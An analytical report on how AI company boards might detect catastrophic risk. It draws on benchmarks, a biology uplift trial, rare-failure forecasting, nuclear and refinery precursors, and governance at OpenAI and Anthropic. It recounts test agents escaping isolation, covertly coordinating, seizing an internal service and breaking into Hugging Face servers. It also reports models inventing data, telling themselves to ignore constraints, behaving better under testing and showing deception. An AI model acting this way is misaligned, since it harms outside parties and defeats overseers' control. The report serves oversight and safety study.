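Some releases bring large jumps. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. METR thought that Mythos 5, two months later, was roughly in line with the existing trend. But Anthropic's August risk report lists as one limitation of its analysis that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

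More frequent testing helps, particularly during training, when the company can still stop before the model is finished. Of the 12 frameworks, only Anthropic's 2025 framework set testing intervals both by the calendar and by the amount of computation used in training. The South Korean company Naver promised a test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored 10% or less on this point.

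A company can also set its limits low enough to allow for a jump in scores from one model to the next. If scores have risen by as much as 27 points between models, and 50% marks actual danger, the company would need to prepare the filters when a model scores about 23%. Managers will then spend money for a long period on a danger that may not arrive, and they will be tempted to raise the limit.

### Novices, experts and biological weapons

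Biology offers the most direct evidence on whether test scores carry over to real-world performance. Leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether access to such models helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

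Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. A board that relied on the written tests or on the forecasters would have overestimated how much these models help a novice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. So few people finished that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the trial tracked. Many participants did not make full use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model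 to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

Anthropic was more worried about newer models. In September 2026 it judged that they had reached its first threshold, for known chemical and biological weapons, but not its second, for novel ones. It expressed some uncertainty about the second judgement, and made the same judgement about Mythos 5.2 in November.

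In one exercise included in the November evidence, people with relevant training used Mythos 5.2 to work on demanding scientific problems. Mowshowitz quotes the results from the model's system card. Graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

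These findings are compatible with the trial. Anthropic tested how much a new model could speed up trained people's thinking, while Hong and colleagues tested novices' hands-on work with models more than a year older. Neither studied a skilled group trying to build a weapon, the case a board most needs to know about.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the second threshold, but wants to know what result would have crossed it. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in advance. The rating stayed the same even though the estimated time saved had nearly doubled. That may well have been right, given the low feasibility scores, but a board can hold management to a threshold only if it knows before the next exercise what result would cross it.

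### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The strongest argument for measurement is that a company can sometimes estimate the probability of a failure it has never seen. Ordinary testing can only put an upper limit on that probability. If a model gives 1,000 harmless answers, the 3/n rule shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Models in public use process billions of queries a day, so even a much lower rate could produce many failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from a small test.

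A model's answers to the same request can vary. A request that the model refuses once might still produce a harmful answer one time in 10,000. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. They estimate it by asking the same question many times, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. The estimate can show how close a query came to causing a failure, even if every answer was harmless.

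Most of the danger comes from the few riskiest queries, so Jones and colleagues then rank the test queries by p and keep the top ten. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect that among the riskiest queries this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten points, extend it to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the result back into a probability.

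Suppose a company tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth riskiest has a one in a million (10^−6) chance, which is roughly what we would expect for the riskiest of 100 queries. So as the number of queries grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the exponent of the riskiest one shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time. The combined chance that at least one of the 100,000 queries receives a harmful answer would be roughly one in eight. A test that took a single answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

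Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against much larger samples. Using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they predicted how risky the worst of up to 90,000 queries would be from a sample of as few as 100. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some forecasts missed so badly that the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries. In a smaller, more realistic experiment that examined the model's actual answers, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether any query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

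Jones and colleagues also tried the method on choices related to loss of control, such as whether a model would seek power or resist a shutdown. They varied a model's standing instructions and forecast its highest probability of choosing the bad option, with an average error of five percentage points. These were multiple-choice questions, and they caution that a model may act differently when it has more freedom.

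Banks attempted the same kind of extrapolation under the AMA, and in both cases a handful of extreme observations determine the estimate. Unlike a bank, which could not collect another thousand years of data to check its curve, an AI company can test its forecast on a sample 100 times larger before relying on it. But the experiments extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, and forecasts for billions of queries would require extrapolating much further.

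The forecast also assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will receive after release. A company can sample ordinary queries from its own traffic, but attackers change their methods when the old ones fail, and Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate the forecasts remain when that happens. They suggest applying the method continuously to live traffic, which would keep the sample up to date and let a company estimate how much longer it could run a model at low risk. This would be a leading indicator in the strict sense, because it could rise before any harmful answer had appeared. But it would estimate only the chance of a harmful answer, and a board would still need a risk model to estimate the chance of an attack from that.

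For loss of control, the assumption that tests resemble real use is harder to defend. If a model can distinguish a test from real work and behaves better in the test, running more test queries only makes the company more certain about how the model behaves in tests.

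## Can near misses warn of a catastrophe?

Near misses can warn of a catastrophe, but a count of them is a poor warning unless someone also works out how close each one came to disaster. A near miss, or precursor, as safety engineers also call it, is an event that would have become a disaster if a remaining safeguard or luck had not stopped it. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so a company can learn from them without waiting for a disaster. They also have an advantage over tests that a model may recognise, because nobody stages them.

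### From near misses to a yearly rate

The expected rate of disasters is the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that the remaining safeguards fail. (Strictly, the first number should include dangerous events that end in disaster, but this makes almost no difference when failures are rare.) An AI company with 20 near misses a year and remaining safeguards that fail once in 1,000 times should expect 0.02 disasters a year, or one every 50 years. If a single weakness undermines several safeguards and raises the failure chance to 1 in 50, the expected rate is 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. The company would record about 20 near misses a year in both cases.

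Tests of individual safeguards can miss a shared weakness of this kind. Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each fails in one near miss out of ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together in one near miss out of 1,000. But suppose that in 2% of near misses, an agent gets a password that switches off all three. Each safeguard's own failure rate can still be one in ten, but all three now fail together in about one near miss out of 50.

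Directors can't reliably estimate the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe from harmless outcomes alone. If all 20 near misses in a year are harmless, the 95% upper bound on that chance is still 14%. At that pace, a company would need about 150 years of harmless near misses to show that the chance was below 1 in 1,000. The company can learn more by recording which safeguards failed in each near miss. A safeguard that fails one time in ten would fail about twice a year, which is often enough to measure its failure rate within several years. A risk model can then combine the safeguards' failure rates, but the company still has to judge how far the safeguards share weaknesses. In the example above, a mistake in that judgment changes the answer by a factor of 20.

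### How the nuclear regulator does it

For more than four decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has made calculations like this about severe damage to a reactor's core. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

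The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains how analysts review reports of equipment failures and other events at working reactors and rank them by how close they came to damaging the core. The analysts take a risk model that lists the sequences of failures leading to core damage, mark as failed whatever actually failed, and calculate the probability that everything else needed for an accident would have failed too. For an event that disrupts the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the result is the chance of core damage given what happened. For a part that was out of order while nothing else went wrong, the result is how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

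Here is a simplified example with invented probabilities. A reactor loses outside power once in 50 years on average, and one of its two emergency generators is out of order for 96 days. The chance of losing outside power during those days is about 0.5%. If the other generator fails to start 2% of the time, and the last line of defence fails 5% of the time, the fault has added about 5 in a million to the chance of core damage. The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it adds at least 1 in 1,000.

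Generator faults of this type are common among real precursors. The NRC's list for 2024 includes several. One failed part at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania appears twice, once for each of the plant's two reactors, so a board that watched only the number of precursors would have counted one fault as two.

Counting near misses also hides how much their severity differs, and severity can have a heavy tail, as it can for losses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had a probability above 1 in a million, 26 were above 1 in 1,000, and three were above 1 in 10. If each event had the lowest probability in its band, those three would account for 84% of the total risk from the 262.

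The programme has nevertheless produced an indicator that a board could use. In the 1990s the NRC adopted a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year across the industry (NRC, 1999). The limit applies only to events that came close to disaster, so trivial reports cannot cause a breach, however many there are. The goal was not very demanding, since 26 significant precursors in 37 years average 0.7 a year. A board could also learn little from it about any one plant, because the programme mainly aims to estimate the risk from all reactors together.

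An AI company would struggle to copy the full method. Reactor engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail, but nobody has comparable data on filters or monitoring systems. AI agents, unlike pumps, may also search for weaknesses. After each incident, though, a company could still ask, as the NRC does, which safeguards had failed, which were left, and how likely those were to hold.

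### A hole in the reactor lid

A precursor is useful only if someone recognises it. On 7 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the six-inch-thick lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes and eaten through the steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the pressurised water at that spot. The lining was not designed to do this, and it had begun to bulge and crack. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, calls this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

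The plant's performance indicators gave no warning. The reactor's unexplained coolant loss had risen, but it stayed well below the licence limit of one gallon a minute. The NRC consistently rated the operator, FirstEnergy, as a "good performer" in the years when the hole was probably growing. GAO found that this rating led to fewer inspections and fewer questions, so the NRC was less likely to discover that the rating was wrong.

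The NRC's inspectors at the plant knew about acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with the same material. They did not know that these could point to a serious problem, and they did not fully report what they had seen to colleagues who might have understood it. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary from the US Department of Energy, mentions two earlier cases of boric acid corrosion, both in 1987, yet the discovery took the NRC and the industry by surprise.

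The NRC came close to forcing an earlier discovery. After cracked tubes turned up at another plant, it asked operators to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut down for refuelling. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then settled for a shutdown in mid-February, even though its own estimate of the risk was above the level it generally accepted. GAO's expert advisers thought the estimate was too low, and so uncertain that it was of questionable value.

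Analysts in the precursor programme later estimated that the hole and other faults at the plant had together raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000, enough to count as a significant precursor. But they could begin the calculation only after someone had found the hole.

The NRC then required more thorough inspections of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognise this kind of corrosion. A task force made 51 recommendations, according to the NRC. Those steps made the same failure less likely to recur. GAO doubted that they would help much with the next unexpected problem, because in 2004 it found that the NRC's oversight still could not reliably detect early signs of declining safety. The NRC had introduced that oversight system, which combined inspections and indicators, only in 2000, to correct weaknesses in the previous one (GAO, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).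 The NRC rejected GAO's recommendation to find additional ways of spotting problems early. GAO did not examine FirstEnergy's conduct, which was then under investigation, so its account explains the regulator's failure better than the company's.

### Injury rates at Texas City

An indicator at BP's Texas City oil refinery was improving before an explosion there, but it measured a different danger. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

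BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its American refineries. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. Most of the injuries counted in these rates come from falls, cuts and strains. The panel concluded that falling injury rates had given BP false confidence that it was controlling the larger hazards. The two kinds of accident have different causes, so a drop in injuries is not evidence that a leak, fire or explosion is less likely.

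The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that eight serious releases of flammable material had come from the same vent stack in earlier years, and that the unit's tower had held too much liquid during most startups. The refinery had not investigated these events. Even a rough count of them, reported separately from injuries, would have given directors a better indication of the chance of an explosion than the injury rate did.

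The Baker Panel urged BP to track both leading and lagging indicators of process safety, and to have an independent monitor report to its board for at least five years. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for the whole industry that sorts indicators into four tiers. Large leaks are at the top, followed by smaller leaks, then times a safety system had to activate, and finally measures of day-to-day discipline such as overdue maintenance. The lower tiers contain far more events, so they should change first if safety worsens.

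It is hard to establish whether the change helped. A refinery that averages two large leaks a year will have four or more in about one year in seven by chance alone, so managers at a single site cannot learn much from its top-tier count. Companies also continued to value the old indicator for some time, at least offshore. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that was drilling a well for BP, killed 11 people. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the national commission that investigated the explosion, managers from BP and the rig's owner were visiting that day and had praised the rig's record of seven years without an accident that made a worker miss work.

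### What people noticed before the Hugging Face breach

AI developers have had precursors of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off and the agents supposedly isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI, whose customers were unaffected, called the episode a "warning shot".

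The table was reconstructed with hindsight. It lists the events that turned out to matter, which people at the time saw among many others. Most of it comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The first row comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

| Date | What people noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees email top executives that the newest models are not properly monitored during tests | Executives answer that testing must move quickly so that models come out on time |
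| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no decision |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents in the hacking test that are using a message board | On-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop |
| 5 July | An internal service fails, and responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of it | They take it offline, block the weaknesses they know about and rebuild it; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
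| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads investigators to OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI stops the test and tells Hugging Face |

The agents had access to Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the intrusion until a week later.

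The employees' emails were the earliest warning and the least specific. Reporters saw the emails, which is good evidence that the employees sent them. In Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the employees, speaking anonymously, say that OpenAI added no security measures in response. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The emails identified the right weakness, since the monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere did not cover these tests. Staff had raised concerns about security practices since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Such long-standing warnings were a good reason to fix the weakness, but nobody could have used them to predict when a failure would come or to decide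 which week to stop a test.

The alert of 27 June was much more specific. Responders correctly traced it to agents that were coordinating through the message board and using it to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. The staff may have treated the alert as normal because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. Staff at Société Générale similarly blamed their alerts about Kerviel on recurring computer faults.

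By 5 July, OpenAI had a near miss in the full sense. Something inside the test environment had taken control of a shared internal service, and only an outage had drawn attention to it. Responders fixed the faults they found, but the leaders in charge did not understand the significance of the message board, which another team had seen in May. The tests restarted two days later with agents that had the same habits, and on 8 July the agents reached the internet again by another route. An analyst following the NRC's method would have assumed that the service could fail again and asked what else would stop the agents from reaching the outside world.

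OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says they "should have". *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

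Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July, and they report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The sighting in late May came before that period, so the public account of it comes only from OpenAI.

### Which indicator would have turned red?

The next table applies some possible limits to these events. The first three are easy to choose now that everyone knows what happened.

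| Indicator and limit | When it would have turned red | Compared with the intrusion on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed case of an agent reaching the internet without permission | Late May | About six weeks before |
| One security alert traced to the company's own agents | 27 June | Two weeks before |
| One outside or unexplained takeover of a shared internal system | 5 July | Six days before |
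| More than 20 unauthorised actions per 10,000 test runs | Possibly never | No warning |
| Any serious incident that staff failed to contain | 20 July | Nine days after |

The last two limits come from the invented dashboard in the first section, and neither would have helped. If a team had logged ten cases of forbidden communication in a million runs, the rate would have been 0.1 per 10,000, one-fiftieth of the level that turns that row amber.

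OpenAI's later analysis gives a more direct reason to distrust the rate. The company went back over a training run that had helped to produce the main model behind the intrusion, and measured how often agents communicated without authorisation. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents passing each other data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. A director watching only the overall rate would have missed that increase. Neither rate was available at the time, because OpenAI measured them only after the breach.

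A quarterly dashboard would almost certainly have arrived too late, whatever it measured. The first quarter ended in March, and the earliest sign of trouble OpenAI has traced dates from 20 April. The second quarter ended on 30 June. If managers need two weeks to prepare the papers, directors would have received them on 14 July, the day after the intrusion ended. A monthly report on May, with the same delay, would have arrived four weeks before the intrusion, but it could have mentioned the message board only if the team that saw it had told whoever compiled the report. In OpenAI's account of those weeks, on-call staff and incident responders made the decisions, and no director appears.

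A limit of one event therefore has to trigger a message on the day it is crossed. The drawback is that agents test boundaries often, so the limit may be crossed constantly. OpenAI does not report how many alerts its security tools raised in May and June or how many were harmless. If there were hundreds, the staff who let the test continue on 27 June were doing what had worked before. But pausing one test for a few days causes little disruption, so a company can tolerate many false alarms.

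OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. Its monitoring now covers the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June the test continued unless someone had a reason to stop it.

According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable, but it probably overstates how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this type of behaviour. A fairer test would be an incident that the engineers had not yet studied. The monitoring would also have given much less notice than people did, since the internal team saw the message board about six weeks before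 the breach.

### Danger, or willingness to report?

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing cases in which its agents had misbehaved. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six. In one, a model in training 27 times left notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. In another, a model invented financial data after failing to find the real figures. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". Outsiders had sometimes reported incidents first, as when agents took over a German wiki page as a message board. The new scheme is voluntary, so the company can still choose what to leave out.

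By mid-October, the number of published cases had reached 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The count had more than tripled in a month because OpenAI was publishing old events faster, not because the agents had become three times as dangerous. Sabin notes that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. One company's disclosure may have prompted others to look for similar incidents or to report ones they already knew about.

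The delay was even longer for a breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent got into the portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A count of publicly known incidents at the end of June, when a warning would have been most useful, would not have included the breach.

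A reported count is the number of incidents, multiplied by the share that people notice, multiplied by the share of those that they report. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in one quarter, notices 20 and reports 10. In the next quarter it has 50, notices 40 and reports 30. Its count has tripled even though its agents have become safer. If the board punishes managers for the higher count, the next one will probably be lower because people notice or report a smaller share of incidents.

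Fear reduces the number of near misses that staff report, whereas better monitoring increases it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They are parties to the dispute, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered them with an internal memo and a public statement. But if they are right that colleagues are afraid, reports of near misses could fall with no change in the danger, and the meaning of a company's indicators would depend partly on how well it protects people who raise concerns.

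Directors can ask for figures that are harder to distort, such as the time between an incident and its discovery, or the share of incidents that outsiders found first. Hugging Face announced its own break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible, which by itself was evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had failed. Directors can also compare the numbers of minor and serious incidents. If people are only reporting more, most of the increase should be in minor events that they previously ignored. Serious events are hard to ignore, so a rise in those suggests that the danger is growing.

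A company can also estimate how many incidents it has missed by comparing two separate searches, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose an automated monitor finds 30 incidents and employees report 20, with 12 on both lists. The monitor found 60% of the incidents that employees reported, so its 30 are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 50. The two lists contain 38 different incidents, so both searches missed roughly 12. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. In practice, both will tend to find the most obvious incidents, so the real number missed is likely to be higher, and the missed incidents may be those in which an agent was best at hiding what it did.

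## What do the boards of AI companies see, and when have they intervened?

A committee of OpenAI's directors can stop the release of a model, and an independent trust can replace most of Anthropic's board. Outsiders know of only a few times when either company's directors overruled or delayed management. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive because it no longer trusted what he told it, not because a risk indicator had crossed a limit.

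### The route to a release at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can intervene.

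The committee's present powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company but appoints all its directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and obtained promises from OpenAI.

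The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places OpenAI's committee under the nonprofit, not the company. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". On the invented dashboard in the first section, a model with a biology score of 45% and filters that stop 96% of attempts would be amber in both rows, and management could release it. The committee could still block that release, for example if the directors doubted that testing had shown the model's full ability. This power is valuable against rare catastrophes because the thresholds are based on guesses.

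The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The company must give the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions in this area. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever safety information that board receives. His access to information is limited, however, because it does not cover anomalies that managers never report to the board.

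Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), expected the committee to have a "pretty active role". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups, points out that outsiders cannot tell how far the approval right extends. OpenAI has published neither the contract that creates it nor its own definition of "safety and security". The campaign also notes that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the document still left out the committee's power to be stricter than the thresholds.

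### Who controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors but has no power over releases. Its trustees hold this power through a special share with no economic value. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, also describes a single share for the seven co-founders, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and lets them choose the other three directors. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the company that holds it. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

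*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong from early October, lists three sitting directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders, and one empty seat that the trust had yet to fill. Filling that seat would have given the trust's directors a four-to-three majority. While it was empty, they could at most tie with the other directors, and under the company's rules at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties.

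It is also unclear how secure the trust's power is. Before the prospectus appeared, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. On that reading, the trust is strongest when employees are divided or share the trustees' concerns, and trustees who tried to slow the company down against the wishes of both groups would probably be overruled.

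Anthropic's trustees have gained more rights to information over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, mentions that the trustees get advance notice of certain important board actions. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its safety framework to require regular briefings for the trustees. They can now ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the company needs their approval of the reviewers it chooses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has separate sections on risk reports, external review and governance.

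According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must both approve a risk report when Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because of a model's marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger the model adds to a world that already contains competitors' models. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 5% with the competitors' models alone and 5.2% once Anthropic releases its own, the marginal risk is only 0.2 percentage points, although the total is far above what most people would accept. Every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, so requiring approval from someone other than management is sensible.

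It is less clear who decides on ordinary releases. Stokel-Walker could not readily tell from the prospectus who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. Trustees who disliked a release could ask for a review of the risk report or replace directors, but both would take time, and an incident can unfold in days. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had access to its systems for three days.

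At Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, founders hold most of the votes, so directors oversee people who can replace them. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework left decisions about dangerous models to internal councils, and Meta's left them to a leadership team. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 gave directors some numerical limits to enforce, but none on capabilities. A released model was supposed to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

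### What OpenAI's directors were not told

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, gave examples in a 2024 interview on The TED AI Show. She said the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched in November 2022. She also said Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it almost impossible for them to judge how well those processes worked.

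According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety board run with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the supporting documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. A dashboard based on Altman's account would have shown all three as green. Unlike Toner, Wells Fargo's directors had accepted the figure they were given, 230 dismissals, without asking what it covered.

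Altman returned four days after his dismissal, following a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

That conclusion does not settle how much the affair was about safety. Toner was a party to the dispute, and the review may well be right that no particular product alarmed the board. But once directors stop believing the chief executive, they can no longer rely on a green indicator, and they have no quick way to get their own information.

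The affair also showed the limits of the board's formal power. The directors were entitled to dismiss Altman, but they could not stop employees from leaving or investors from withholding money. A committee that asks for two more weeks of testing provokes much less resistance, because nobody has to choose between the board and the chief executive. A modest power that directors are willing to use several times a year may be more useful against a rare catastrophe than a drastic one that they can use only once.

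### Who delayed what

| Episode | Who is known to have acted | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023 | OpenAI's board | Loss of trust |
| Two formal requests to delay a model, before mid-May 2026 | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Not public |
| Pause in some work on Astra, summer 2026 | OpenAI's management | The model was approaching the company's "critical" level for hacking |
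| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's management | Results of alignment tests |
| Delay to Anthropic's next training run, November 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive announced it | A wish to improve security and alignment |

The two formal requests are the best evidence that directors at an AI company have delayed a model for safety reasons. Kolter described them under oath in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Not For Private Gain, he added that the committee had asked for more data before its final review on many other occasions, and that this had also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

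It isn't public which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. A test result may have crossed a limit, or the directors may have been uneasy about a model that had passed every test. It is also unclear how many models they reviewed. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that the Israeli boards they studied disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3% of issues. With two delays, the committee would be far more demanding than those boards if it reviewed ten models, but slightly less demanding if it reviewed 100. Management's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

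The pause in work on Astra is the clearest case of a capability threshold changing what a company did. OpenAI paused some of its training and testing as the model approached the critical level. The Preparedness Framework did not set out what safeguards a model at that level would need, though OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was therefore improvising its safeguards when it needed them. Campos and colleagues would pair each capability threshold with a minimum for the safeguards. Without one, OpenAI had a reason to stop but no agreed test for when it was safe to continue. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and promised to update the framework.

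A month later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The decision clearly relied on measurements of some kind, though a "standard" can be either a number fixed in advance or a judgement about a set of results.

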